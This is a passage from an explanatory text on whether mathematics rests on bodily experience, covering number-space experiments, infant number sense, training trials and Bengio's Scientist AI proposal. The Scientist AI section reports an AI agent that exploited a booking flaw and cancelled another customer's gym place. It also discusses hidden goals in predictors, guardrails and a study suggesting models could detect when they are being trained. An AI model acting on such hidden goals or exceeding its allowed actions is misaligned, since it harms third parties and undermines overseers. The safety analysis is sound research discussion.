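Lakoff and Núñez also claimed to have refuted Platonism, the view that numbers exist independently of anyone's mind. The philosopher James Robert Brown reports this claim with obvious scepticism in *Metaphor*. Winter and Yoshimi think findings about how people reason can't establish what numbers are. They also raise the old problem that if mathematics is located in human minds, 2 + 2 = 4 might be false for a creature with a different sort of mind. They suggest in reply that people keep adjusting their mathematics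 to fit regularities in the physical world, so creatures with different bodies should arrive at similar mathematics. If that works, it should apply to machines as well, and having a body like ours would be one of several ways to arrive at arithmetic.

### Small numbers on the left

Much of the laboratory evidence for the bodily view concerns space. In 1993 Dehaene and two colleagues asked people to press one of two keys to report whether a number was odd or even. People answered faster with the left hand for small numbers and with the right hand for large ones, although the question was not about size. Psychologists call this the SNARC effect, short for spatial-numerical association of response codes. According to Winter and Yoshimi, researchers have replicated it more than a hundred times. The effect fits the idea that people place numbers along a path.

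But the direction of the path seems to come from reading. The effect reverses in Palestinians and in Lebanese Arabic speakers, who write from right to left. It also depends on the range of numbers in the experiment: people respond to 5 faster with the left hand when the range is 4 to 9, and faster with the right when it is 0 to 5. The effect may not be specific to numbers. *Registered Replication Report on Fischer, Castel, Dodd, and Pratt (2003)* (Colling, Szűcs and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which people memorised an ordered list of fruits and vegetables, then responded faster with the left hand to items from early in the list and with the right hand to later ones.

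In 2003, Martin Fischer and colleagues reported a different experiment that seemed to show a deeper link between number and space, because merely seeing a digit moved people's attention. A digit (1, 2, 8 or 9) appeared in the middle of a screen, followed by a white circle on the left or right. People pressed the same key wherever the circle was, so the effect couldn't come from choosing between a left and a right response. People noticed circles on the left sooner after small digits and circles on the right sooner after large ones. Zanolie and Pecher (2014) explained in *Number-induced shifts in spatial attention* that this mattered for metaphor because, if a number line becomes active whenever someone sees a number, the line might be essential to how people represent numbers.

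The original experiment had ten participants. Colling and colleagues repeated it in 17 laboratories with 1,105 participants, after publicly registering their methods and analysis. In the table, a positive figure means people were faster when the digit and the side matched as predicted.

| Delay between digit and circle | Fischer and colleagues, 10 people | Colling and colleagues, 1,105 people |
|---|---|---|
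| 250 ms | −5 ms | −0.05 ms |
| 500 ms | 18 ms | 1.06 ms |
| 750 ms | 23 ms | 0.19 ms |
| 1,000 ms | 11 ms | 0.18 ms |

The effect went in the predicted direction half the time, as expected by chance. If the true effect were about 6 ms, in the middle of the earlier published estimates, about 16 of the 17 laboratories should have found a statistically significant result. Colling and colleagues consider even the difference of about 1 ms at the 500 ms delay too small for any plausible mechanism to produce. Finger-counting habits, handedness, reading direction and skill at mathematics did not substantially change the effect, although few participants read from right to left.

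This failure doesn't cast doubt on the original SNARC effect, and Colling and colleagues say that it doesn't refute the mental number line either. But it removes what had looked like the best evidence that the line is part of the number concept. Galarraga, Pratt and Cochrane (2021), in *Is the attentional SNARC effect truly attentional?*, did find an effect with another task, in which people judged which of two targets appeared first. When the researchers rearranged the task so that attention and response pointed to opposite sides, the effect followed the response.

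Winter and Yoshimi add two findings that fit poorly with the constitutive view. There is little evidence that the strength of the SNARC effect is related to mathematical ability, and professional mathematicians don't show the effect. Still, children who learn to calculate on an imagined abacus get better at arithmetic, which is good evidence that concrete, bodily aids can be conducive to learning mathematics.

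### What mathematicians picture

Keyboard experiments with single digits are very different from research mathematics. McCollum (2022), in *Sensorimotor Underpinnings of Mathematical Imagination*, used a task somewhat closer to it, asking 11 mathematicians to imagine graphs with their eyes closed. They pictured a coordinate plane, curves such as y = x² and y = 1/x, and spirals around a cylinder and a cone. They did this sitting up and lying on their backs, fronts and sides, so that their heads were at different angles to gravity.

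Posture often changed what they imagined. Planes wobbled, drifted or tilted halfway between the body's "up" and the room's. One mathematician lying on a couch raised the plane so that it wouldn't be inside the couch back. Another, who worked by feeling rather than seeing, imagined a curved plane, all of it within reach of an imaginary arm. We wouldn't expect a purely abstract object to depend on a person's posture or reach, so these reports are decent evidence that people imagine graphs with some of the systems they use to see and move.

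However, only eight of the 11 habitually visualised. One used bodily feeling, and two didn't habitually use mental imagery at all. McCollum notes that von Neumann apparently didn't visualise either. So a person can be a mathematician without habitual imagery, though this doesn't show that they could have become one without a body. The study is also small, relies on people's own descriptions, and involved imagining graphs, which are already spatial. Proofs in algebra might have prompted less spatial imagery.

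### Bodily concepts at second hand

A language model has never taken stones from a pile, but its training text contains many sentences in which people take numbers away, call them high or low, and describe them as approaching a limit. If Lakoff and Núñez are right, these phrases reflect the bodily experience that mathematics came from. A model might learn enough from them to reason as if it had that experience.

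Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of human experience text conveys. They took about 4,442 English words that people had already rated for features such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, and for how much people experience it through each sense or through actions of body parts such as the hands and legs. They then gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, all of them now old. The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked instead how much *human beings* experience each thing.

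The models generally agreed with people most on non-bodily features, less on the senses, and least on bodily action. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness but at 0.66 for the hands and arms. Xu and colleagues also tested whether each model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on non-bodily features, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on action. All six of those sensory and action results came from GPT-4, which was trained on images as well as text.

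Training on images seemed to help most with features that people connect with sight, and it was also associated with better ratings for touch. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) tested 21 newer models on a related task, listing properties of abstract concepts rather than rating them, and still found a large and consistent gap between models and people.

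These models matched people least on action, and all four grounding metaphors are about action. Yet their successors have become extremely good at mathematics, which is some evidence that arithmetic doesn't require a humanlike grasp of gathering and walking. The evidence is indirect because the study involved no mathematics. A model's rating of how strongly people connect "flower" with their hands may have little to do with what it learns from "take two from five". A model could also rate thousands of words differently from people and still inherit the few patterns that arithmetic uses.

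### Counting coffee mugs

Newer evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a set of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of the questions correctly on a single try. For 92.4% of the groups, it got all four variants right on four tries each.

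Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). More than half of the counting errors were near misses. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with symbols. When the team reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for getting a whole group right fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision.

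People showed the opposite pattern. Working without calculators, they were least accurate on the mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and most accurate on the visual ones (84%). The models averaged 98% and 83%. Only the order of the categories is comparable, because the people answered a larger set of questions, including some the team later discarded. The team also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail at ordinary things. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people.

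This result counts against a simple version of the bodily view. Counting the objects in front of you is about as close as anyone can get to the experience that arithmetic supposedly comes from, and it is one of the things these models do worst. They can multiply large numbers and still miscount the keys on a ring. So being good at arithmetic doesn't require being equally good at the activity that may have given people the idea of it.

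The mistakes may come from how the models process images rather than from their lack of a body, and a better method might fix them without embodiment. GPT-6.2 Astra already got 90% of the visual groups completely right, compared with 98% of the mathematical ones. The results also don't rule out that the models inherited knowledge grounded in bodily experience, since they learned arithmetic from people who can count objects such as mugs.

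This kind of inheritance is hard to rule out for any system, because even a prover trained only on Lean would start from definitions chosen by people with bodies. But the prover would be given the laws of addition without the experience of handling objects, such as stones, that those laws are said to come from. If this counts as second-hand embodiment, then every machine that does mathematics has it, and it gives no reason to expect the prover to know that stones are heavy or that people throw them.

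## Scientist AI: broad knowledge without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, and a dozen colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025. Unlike a prover trained only on Lean, it would know about stones and the people who throw them. It could estimate how likely a thrown stone is to break a particular window, but it would have no preference about whether the window breaks. Like Ngo, they think an AI can understand the world without trying to change it.

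Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a case from Australia in which an AI system had both knowledge and a goal. A man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent noticed that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a place, so it removed the person at the front of the queue, and then couldn't put that person back. A system with the same knowledge but no goals could have told the man that cancelling someone else's place would move him up. Nobody would have lost a place unless he or another program acted on the answer.

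### Theories and answers

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide the system into two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the observations, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. The probability of a theory depends on how well it fits the data and on how short it is:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × 2^(−L)

Here L is the theory's length in bits. A theory 10 bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable, and it has to give the observed data 1,024 times as much probability as the shorter theory does for the two to become equally probable.

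The inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. Suppose two theories about a new drug both fit the trial results. The first has a probability of 70% and implies a 1% risk of liver damage, while the second has a probability of 30% and implies a 40% risk. The machine should answer 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40% = 12.7%. Ordinary training often settles on a single explanation that fits, and if that were the first theory, the system would report 1%.

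No computer could list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues expect this to take less real data than today's methods, because the network can also train on artificial examples generated from the theories. Their example is Go, whose rules fit on one page of code, although playing well takes a large network. AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from those rules. But its programmers could give it the rules, whereas Scientist AI would have to learn the rules of the world for itself. Bengio and colleagues concede that this approach has generally done less well in such cases.

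### Claims and facts

A language model learns to predict what people write, including a great deal that is false or self-serving. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address this by rewriting the training data, a step they call epistemic contextualisation. The rewritten data present as facts direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs, and proven statements. Nearly everything else becomes a record of what a particular source said and when.

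Lu and Bengio's example is a company that says its product is safe. Suppose the product is a floor varnish, and the system starts with a 50% probability that it is safe. Companies with safe varnishes call them safe 95% of the time. Companies with unsafe varnishes call them safe 80% of the time, because they want to sell them. The company's statement is therefore only slight evidence, and raises the probability to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.4), or about 54%. Next, the varnish fails a laboratory test that safe varnishes fail 10% of the time and unsafe ones 70% of the time.

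| What the system has seen | Statement stored as a fact | Statement stored as a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The company's statement | 100% | 54% |
| The statement and the failed test | 100% | 15% |

A system that has stored the statement as a fact can't learn anything from the test and has to treat the failure as bad luck. Keeping track of sources also prevents repeated claims from counting as new evidence. If ten websites copy the company's press release, a system that counted them as independent sources would reach 87% before the test, while one that identified them as copies would stay at 54%.

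The system would have to learn figures like 95% and 80% from other cases in which it had both claims and measurements. This is easier for varnish than for politics or history, where there is often nothing to measure. Bengio and colleagues assume that the distinction between "someone said x" and "x" will carry over to such subjects. They suggest checking this by asking a trained system both versions of the same question. If the distinction doesn't carry over, "x is true" might come to mean something like "people would say that x is true".

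The rewriting may be the hardest part to build. The paper sets out what it has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm. The paper sensibly counts "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact and a Flat Earth Society statement as a claim, but somebody or something has to make that decision for billions of documents. A program that could do so would need a lot of world knowledge of its own, and would probably be a language model with the usual tendencies of language models.

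### The Predictor and the Explainer

The main part of the 2026 design is a neural network called the Predictor. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), an estimate of how probable y is. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from a broad prior over causal models of the world and updating on every record in the data. The paper calls a Predictor honest if this posterior is its only target. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be misleading or the network may lack the computing power to approximate the posterior closely.

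Hard questions need intermediate steps, and a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes them. For a mathematical conjecture, it might propose a proof sketch that depends on a lemma. Suppose the Predictor assigns the lemma a 60% probability of being true, and the conjecture a 99% probability if the lemma holds and 20% if it doesn't. The Predictor's answer is then 0.6 × 99% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 67%, and it can average over several sketches in the same way. The Explainer only suggests what to consider, and the Predictor evaluates every suggestion. When a source makes a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its suggestions, so the Predictor always evaluates whether the varnish is safe when it considers the varnish company's statement.

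The Explainer does have a little agency, like a prover choosing a lemma, because it learns to pick statements that will help explain something.

### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues think hidden goals come mainly from two sources. Models learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then reward the models for the effects of their answers. Rewriting the data is meant to deal with the first. For the second, they require what they call consequence-invariant training. The Predictor may learn to forecast what will happen if someone publishes its answers, but training must never reward it for making those things happen. Developers also must not release several versions and keep whichever turned out best. They can add what they observe after release to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

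A bank run shows why it isn't enough to reward accuracy. Suppose customers read the Predictor's estimate of the chance that their bank will fail. If the estimate is below 20%, they stay calm and the real chance is 5%. If it is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 97%. Either 5% or 97% would be a correct forecast once published. But the outcome is more certain at 97%, so a system rewarded for its accuracy after release would do slightly better by announcing 97%, which would probably ruin the bank. In the proposed design, the Predictor only works out what would follow from each announcement. Separate software then chooses between them by written criteria, such as which has the lower expected harm.

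The paper also states the requirement mathematically. Roughly, if two futures are equally likely under the prior, swapping them shouldn't change how training proceeds. In one example, a counter moves left or right at each step, and the published prediction affects the direction. A Predictor that respects the left–right symmetry can't drive the counter to +5 from every starting point, because the mirror image of that behaviour would drive it to −5. It could still drive the counter to zero, which is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore rules out many kinds of steering, but not all.

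### The guardrail

In the paper, software called the scaffold surrounds the Predictor and controls what the system releases. It includes a guardrail that queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system gives an answer and if it says nothing. The guardrail then compares the log-odds of the two probabilities, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). If answering would raise the probability of harm from 1% to 3%, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system would withhold the answer.

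The same check works on actions that another AI proposes. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the problem, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding software compares these estimates with limits that people have set. A guardrail might have stopped the gym agent too, if someone had listed harm to other customers as a risk to check. People have to choose which harms to check, and the 2026 paper describes this as a very difficult question that it doesn't resolve. The paper also assumes that saying nothing is the cautious option, which isn't always true in an emergency.

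### The safety theorem

A guardrail is no use if the Predictor behind it has learned to call harmful things safe. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

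R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training loss, counting all the Predictors that random initialisation could produce. Training loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the ideal. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

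The proof takes only a few lines, because nearly everything depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because nothing in the training rewards danger, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. They also assume that nobody has rigged the data or the prior, and that the ideal posterior would be safe enough behind the guardrail. The theorem covers every stage of training. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would approach the ideal posterior, and the argument wouldn't need R or C.

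They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 important turns of conversation with each of 100 users. If the misjudgements are independent and each has a probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The paper offers this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. But they might be strongly correlated. A Predictor that had learned one false rule, such as that warm agreement never hurts anyone, could make all 10,000 mistakes at once, and the probability of that might be closer to 1% than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues could reply that such a broad error should raise the loss, especially as they require training to give safety questions some minimum weight. That would help, but the theorem requires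 dangerous Predictors to be rare at high levels of loss as well as low ones.

They acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't show that R is small.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only one danger, a Predictor with hidden goals of its own. It doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people using an honest Predictor to do harm, or interactions between several Predictors. The paper also acknowledges that the network might contain beliefs it can't express as statements, which the Explainer would never reveal.

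Probably the most important gap is that no guarantee covers agents built on the Predictor. The 2025 paper explains how a program could turn the Predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers and including the results in the next question. Yudkowsky had found the same weakness in Ngo's hypothetical planner. The Predictor would be well suited to this use, since the 2026 paper argues that it should retain the information needed to predict human text as well as a language model does. Scientist AI is therefore a plan for avoiding goals that nobody chose, but it doesn't stop people from adding their own.

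### Who decides what to investigate

One objection is that good inquiry is goal-directed, since somebody has to choose what to look up, simulate or test. A system that only answers questions might do worse than one that also chooses which questions to ask.

Bengio and colleagues reply that people, or scaffold code that people can read and audit, can do the choosing instead of the Predictor. The system may search a database or run a program to answer the current question more accurately, and the Predictor then receives the results as information rather than as a reward. If a trained component picks the searches, its success should be measured by better predictions rather than by any effect on the world.

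This is a good answer when the options are few and easy to compare. A short program can score 50 possible searches by how much each should reduce the uncertainty, and anyone can check what it does. But nobody knows how to write down how good scientists decide which problem deserves a year of work. A trained network might learn to do it, but reading the code around that network would reveal little about why it chose one problem over another. The design would then contain a learned component with some agency, and Ngo and Yudkowsky never settled whether such limited agency stays harmless.

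### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars.

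Scientist AI had fewer working systems to show. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic Canadian article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail that estimates whether actions by systems such as Claude and Gemini would cause harm, and blocks the risky ones. The article gives no test results. LawZero may well have prototypes that it hasn't described, but the public case for Scientist AI still rests mainly on argument.

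LawZero lists a study of how existing language models respond to two kinds of random disturbance inside their networks, one of which developers use during training. The study raises the possibility that a model could use such disturbances to detect when it is being trained. That is a reason to worry about current models, but it doesn't test the proposed alternative. Researchers have also used neural networks to approximate Bayesian posteriors over theories, but as of the 2025 paper, only for short theories in particular domains and with networks much smaller than the leading models.

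Even a successful guardrail in 2027 might leave the main claim untested. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues plan to build a guardrail in the short term by fine-tuning an existing language model, and to train a new system from scratch in the long term. They say that starting from a language model could still provide evidence that their method improves safety and reasoning. But that guardrail would get much of its knowledge from a model that had learned by imitating people, so it couldn't show that a system can learn as much about the world without ever being trained to imitate them.

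## Number sense in infants and its link to school mathematics

Newborns have never gathered stones or walked along a path, the activities that Lakoff and Núñez think arithmetic comes from, and they don't know any number words. But they seem to have an approximate number sense, the ability to judge roughly how many items there are without counting. Many psychologists have thought that school mathematics grows out of this ability. If they are right, mathematics may rest on perception, and a theorem prover trained only on Lean would lack something that every human mathematician started with.

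### Syllables and shapes

Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*, tested babies in a Paris maternity hospital who were on average 49 hours old. Each baby listened for two minutes to syllables repeated in groups of a fixed size, such as four or 12. The sounds then continued while four pictures of brightly coloured shapes appeared one at a time. Two pictures had as many shapes as each group had syllables, and the other two had a different number. Observers who didn't know which picture was on the screen timed how long the baby looked at it.

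| Numbers compared | Ratio | Babies who looked longer at the matching number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | 3 to 1 | 15 of 16 |
| 6 and 18 | 3 to 1 | 15 of 16 |
| 4 and 8 | 2 to 1 | 11 of 16 |

If babies looked at random, at least 15 of 16 would favour the matching pictures in about one in 3,900 experiments, and at least 11 would in about one in ten. So the babies could tell numbers apart at a ratio of three to one, but perhaps not at two to one.

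The babies might have been responding to something other than number, such as how long the sounds lasted or how much colour was on the screen. The researchers therefore made groups of four and 12 syllables last equally long, using shorter syllables in the larger groups. In the pictures, the shapes had the same size and spacing whatever their number, so 12 shapes filled more of the screen than four. Babies who just liked fuller pictures would have preferred 12 shapes whatever they had heard, but half the babies had heard groups of four.

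The study was small, and its results describe only about half the babies tested, because the researchers excluded another 50, mostly for fussing or falling asleep. Some researchers also doubt that people perceive number directly. *Neural adaptation to non-symbolic number and visual shape* argues that people work it out from other visual features that vary with it. But Anobile, Guerrini and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous perception of numerosity in pre-school children*, found that young children spontaneously judged groups by number rather than by area or density. The newborn result is also hard to explain by visual features, since the babies had to match what they saw to what they heard.

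Lakoff and Núñez allowed for some inborn arithmetic, but only with tiny numbers. These babies responded to numbers as large as 18 before they'd had any practice handling objects, so a rough sense of larger numbers doesn't have to come from that practice. It may still come indirectly from having bodies, because evolution could have favoured animals that were good at judging amounts of food or numbers of rivals. *Origins of Knowledge* describes similar abilities in newly hatched chicks.

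### How rough the number sense is

In the standard model, someone who looks at n items without counting them makes an estimate drawn from a normal distribution with mean n and standard deviation wn. Psychologists call w the Weber fraction, and a smaller w means a more precise number sense. If w is 0.2, the standard deviation is 2 for estimates of 10 dots and 20 for estimates of 100 dots.

To decide which of two groups is larger, the person compares two such estimates. Suppose the groups have a and b items, with b the larger. The difference between the estimates also follows a bell curve, with mean b − a and standard deviation w√(a² + b²). The person gets the answer wrong when this difference comes out negative:

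P(error) = Φ(−(b − a) / (w√(a² + b²)))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. With w = 0.2, the mean difference for 10 dots against 12 is 2 and its standard deviation is about 3.12, so the probability of an error is Φ(−0.64), or about 26%. For 10 dots against 20, it is Φ(−2.24), or about 1%.

Only the ratio matters in this model. People should be wrong 26% of the time on 100 against 120 as well, though the groups now differ by 20 dots, and 47% of the time on 100 against 102, which is barely better than chance. *How Humans Count* (Piazza and Izard, 2009) reports the same dependence on ratio in infants, in adults from remote cultures and in other animals. The number sense also sharpens with age. Izard and colleagues report that babies can reliably tell apart numbers in a 2:1 ratio by six months and a 3:2 ratio by nine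 months.

An estimate of this kind can't distinguish a large number from the next one. Someone with w = 0.2 who looked at 486 dots would guess between 389 and 583 about two-thirds of the time, and exactly 486 about once in 250 tries. Unlike Lean's definition of the whole numbers, the number sense has no rule for getting from one number to the next. Making it more precise would only raise the point at which neighbouring numbers become indistinguishable.

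Number sense has some of the structure of arithmetic. People can roughly add and subtract groups of dots. *The Functional and Neural Mechanisms of Numerosity Processing* (Fornaciai, Park and Arrighi, 2022) describes an experiment in which children who couldn't yet do simple division could still divide groups approximately. So a child may already have some idea of division before first seeing the division sign.

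### Comparing dots and doing mathematics

If school mathematics depended heavily on the number sense, people with a sharper number sense should be much better at mathematics. *Associations of non-symbolic and symbolic numerical magnitude processing with mathematical competence* (Schneider, Beeres and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 45 articles on 17,201 people. Participants picked the larger of two groups of dots or of two written numbers, and also took a mathematics test. Skill with dots correlated with mathematics scores at 0.24, and skill with written numbers at 0.30.

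A correlation of 0.24 is weak. If both scores follow bell curves, someone in the top half at comparing dots has about a 58% chance of being in the top half at mathematics, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

The strength of the link depended on the kind of mathematics. With results for dots and written numbers combined, the correlation was 0.41 for tests of early abilities such as counting, 0.38 for mental arithmetic, and only about 0.2 for tests based on a school curriculum. The correlation was nearly as strong in adults as in young children, even though the differences between tests seem to suggest that the ability matters most at the beginning. Schneider and colleagues suggest that an early advantage might carry over into later learning, but they note that few studies have followed the same people for long enough to check.

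The link could also have other causes. Comparing dots takes attention and self-control, which also help with mathematics. An earlier meta-analysis that Schneider and colleagues discuss found a correlation of 0.27 in studies that did not control for general abilities such as these, and 0.16 in studies that did. *The Mediating Relation between Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Foundations of Math Competence* (Price and Fuchs, 2016) found that, among 150 third-graders, skill with written digits fully accounted for the link between comparing dots and mathematics. Learning mathematics may also improve the number sense. *Fluency in symbolic arithmetic refines the approximate number system in parietal cortex*, which followed 38 children for about two years from the age of ten, concludes that practice with arithmetic makes the number sense more precise.

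### Practice with dots

Training experiments can separate these explanations. In 2013 the psychologists Joonkoo Park and Elizabeth Brannon had adults practise arithmetic with dots. A group of dots moved behind a box on a screen, and then either more dots joined them or some came out. Participants compared the number of dots they imagined behind the box with the number in a new group. After six or ten sessions of 25 minutes, they had improved more at adding and subtracting two- and three-digit numbers than people who had practised other tasks. Park and Brannon got the same result the next year, and so did a separate team in 2018.

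Many researchers took this as strong evidence that people use the number sense in arithmetic throughout their lives. But the training hadn't made anyone's Weber fraction smaller, so if arithmetic had improved, it wasn't because the number sense had become sharper.

In *Failure to replicate the benefit of approximate arithmetic training*, Szkudlarek, Park and Brannon (2021) report four more experiments with 318 adults. Practice with dots improved arithmetic no more than the control tasks did in any of them. They preregistered the last experiment, which was large enough to have a 99% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the original one. Two of the three researchers had made the original discovery, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the failure.

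Other studies have found similar results. *A multilevel meta-analysis on the causal effect of approximate number system training (2021)* pooled 11 studies with a total of 754 people. Training the number sense raised scores on ordinary mathematics by 0.11 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The estimate fell to about zero after a correction for bias toward publishing positive results.

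Results with children are a little more encouraging. In *Effects of Non-Symbolic Approximate Number Practice on Symbolic Numerical Abilities*, Pakistani children who had just practised adding groups of dots did exact addition faster than children who had practised with line lengths or brightness. But the researchers hadn't measured the children's arithmetic beforehand. *Approximate Arithmetic Training Improves Informal Math Performance in Low Achieving Preschoolers* found no overall benefit among 157 preschoolers, but those who began with low scores gained more from practising with dots than from a letter game. The researchers had predicted a benefit for everyone, and looked at the low scorers separately after they didn't find one. Ferres-Forga and Halberda, in *Approximate number system discrimination training for 7-8 year olds*, also found a benefit only among children who had started with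 low scores, and only in approximate arithmetic. This pattern is worth taking seriously because two studies found it, but weak effects in subgroups often disappear in larger trials.

### The Delhi preschools

*Cognitive science in the field* (Dillon, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest trial, which followed 1,540 children with an average age of 4.9 years in 214 preschools in poor neighbourhoods of Delhi. In some preschools, chosen at random, the children played mathematical games for three hours a week over four months. They compared and added groups of dots, moved along a board by matching shapes to steps, picked out the odd shape in a set and found places on simple maps. In a second set of preschools, children played games with the same rules but with faces instead of numbers and shapes, and had to judge feelings or follow a gaze. A third set kept to their usual lessons.

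The mathematical games did improve performance on a test of finding the odd shape. Children who had played them scored 36% soon afterwards, compared with 29% for those who had played the face games and 25% for those who had played neither. The table gives the advantage of the mathematical games over ordinary lessons, in standard deviations.

| Time since the games ended | Intuitive number and shape | Number words, numerals and shape names |
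|---|---|---|
| 0–3 months | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 6–9 months | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 12–15 months | 0.32 | 0.04 |

The intuitive gains lasted more than a year, even though the children no longer had the games. The gains in symbolic mathematics had vanished by the middle of the first year of primary school. Poor tests probably don't explain this loss, since older children did better and children who scored well once tended to score well again. The two kinds of skill correlated strongly in these children, as they do in American children. Correlations alone would have given good support to the theory that the trial contradicted.

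Dillon and colleagues call the answer a decisive "no", but that is somewhat too strong. If the whole correlation of 0.24 between dots and mathematics were causal, an improvement of 0.32 standard deviations in intuitive skill would raise school mathematics by only about 0.24 × 0.32 = 0.08 standard deviations. The last estimate was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.06 to 0.14, so the trial can't rule out an effect of 0.08. It does make a large benefit unlikely, at least in the first year of schools like these.

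The researchers suggest that the games might help more if they linked the dots directly to numerals, or if children played them while learning formal arithmetic. That seems reasonable, but if the games then helped, part of the benefit would come from teaching numerals.

### Exact numbers without count words

If the number sense can't tell 486 from 487, people need another way to do so. Studies of people with few or no number words suggest that telling such numbers apart depends largely on having memorised a list of count words.

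The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers. In 2008 Michael Frank and colleagues laid out spools of thread and asked Pirahã adults to lay out the same number of balloons. The adults were nearly always right when they could put a balloon opposite each spool. They made more mistakes when the researchers hid the spools before the adults responded or set them in a line pointing away from the participant. Other researchers have found mistakes even in the easiest version of the task. So the Pirahã can often see that two groups match exactly, but they have trouble remembering an exact number once the group is out of sight.

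The Munduruku, another Amazonian people, have words for numbers up to about five but use most of them loosely. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues found that Munduruku adults compared and added large groups of dots almost as well as French adults did. They found exact subtraction much harder. After watching some dots go into a can and some come out, they had to say how many remained, and their accuracy fell as the starting number rose above about four.

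Both peoples also live in societies that rarely need exact numbers, which could explain the results just as well as the lack of number words. Deaf adults in Nicaragua known as homesigners are therefore a useful comparison. They never learned a spoken or signed language and communicate with gestures of their own, but they live among people who count, and they earn and spend money. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues tested four of them in 2011. The homesigners used their fingers to show numbers, but above three they often held up the wrong number, usually close to the right one. They had similar trouble laying out a group of objects to match the number in another group. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school did much better.

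The homesigners had fingers, objects to handle and good reasons to care about quantities, yet they didn't develop reliable exact numbers above three. This is a problem for any account in which exact arithmetic grows naturally out of gathering objects. It fits better with Núñez's later view that people get exact numbers from their culture. A training study by Hyde, Mou and colleagues (2021) offers some direct support for this view, with initial evidence that learning number symbols helps children think about exact equality. Children may still need the small exact numbers they can see at a glance in order to learn what the first few count words mean.

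A theorem prover would have exact numbers from the start. Its position would be nearly the opposite of the homesigners', because it would have a complete system of symbols but no experience of the things people use those symbols to count.

### Potatoes, onions and long division

Children can use exact numbers all day and still do badly at school arithmetic. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, studied children who sell goods in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Researchers posed as customers and asked for unusual quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to work out the prices of 16 and 21 rupees, ask for the total of 37, and give 163 rupees in change from a 200-rupee note.

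In Kolkata, at least 95% of the 201 children got each sale right within two tries, and most did it in their heads. On a standard school test, only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, although most had stayed in school long enough to learn how. In Delhi, the researchers also tested children from nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

| Task in Delhi | Market children | Schoolchildren |
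|---|---|---|
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
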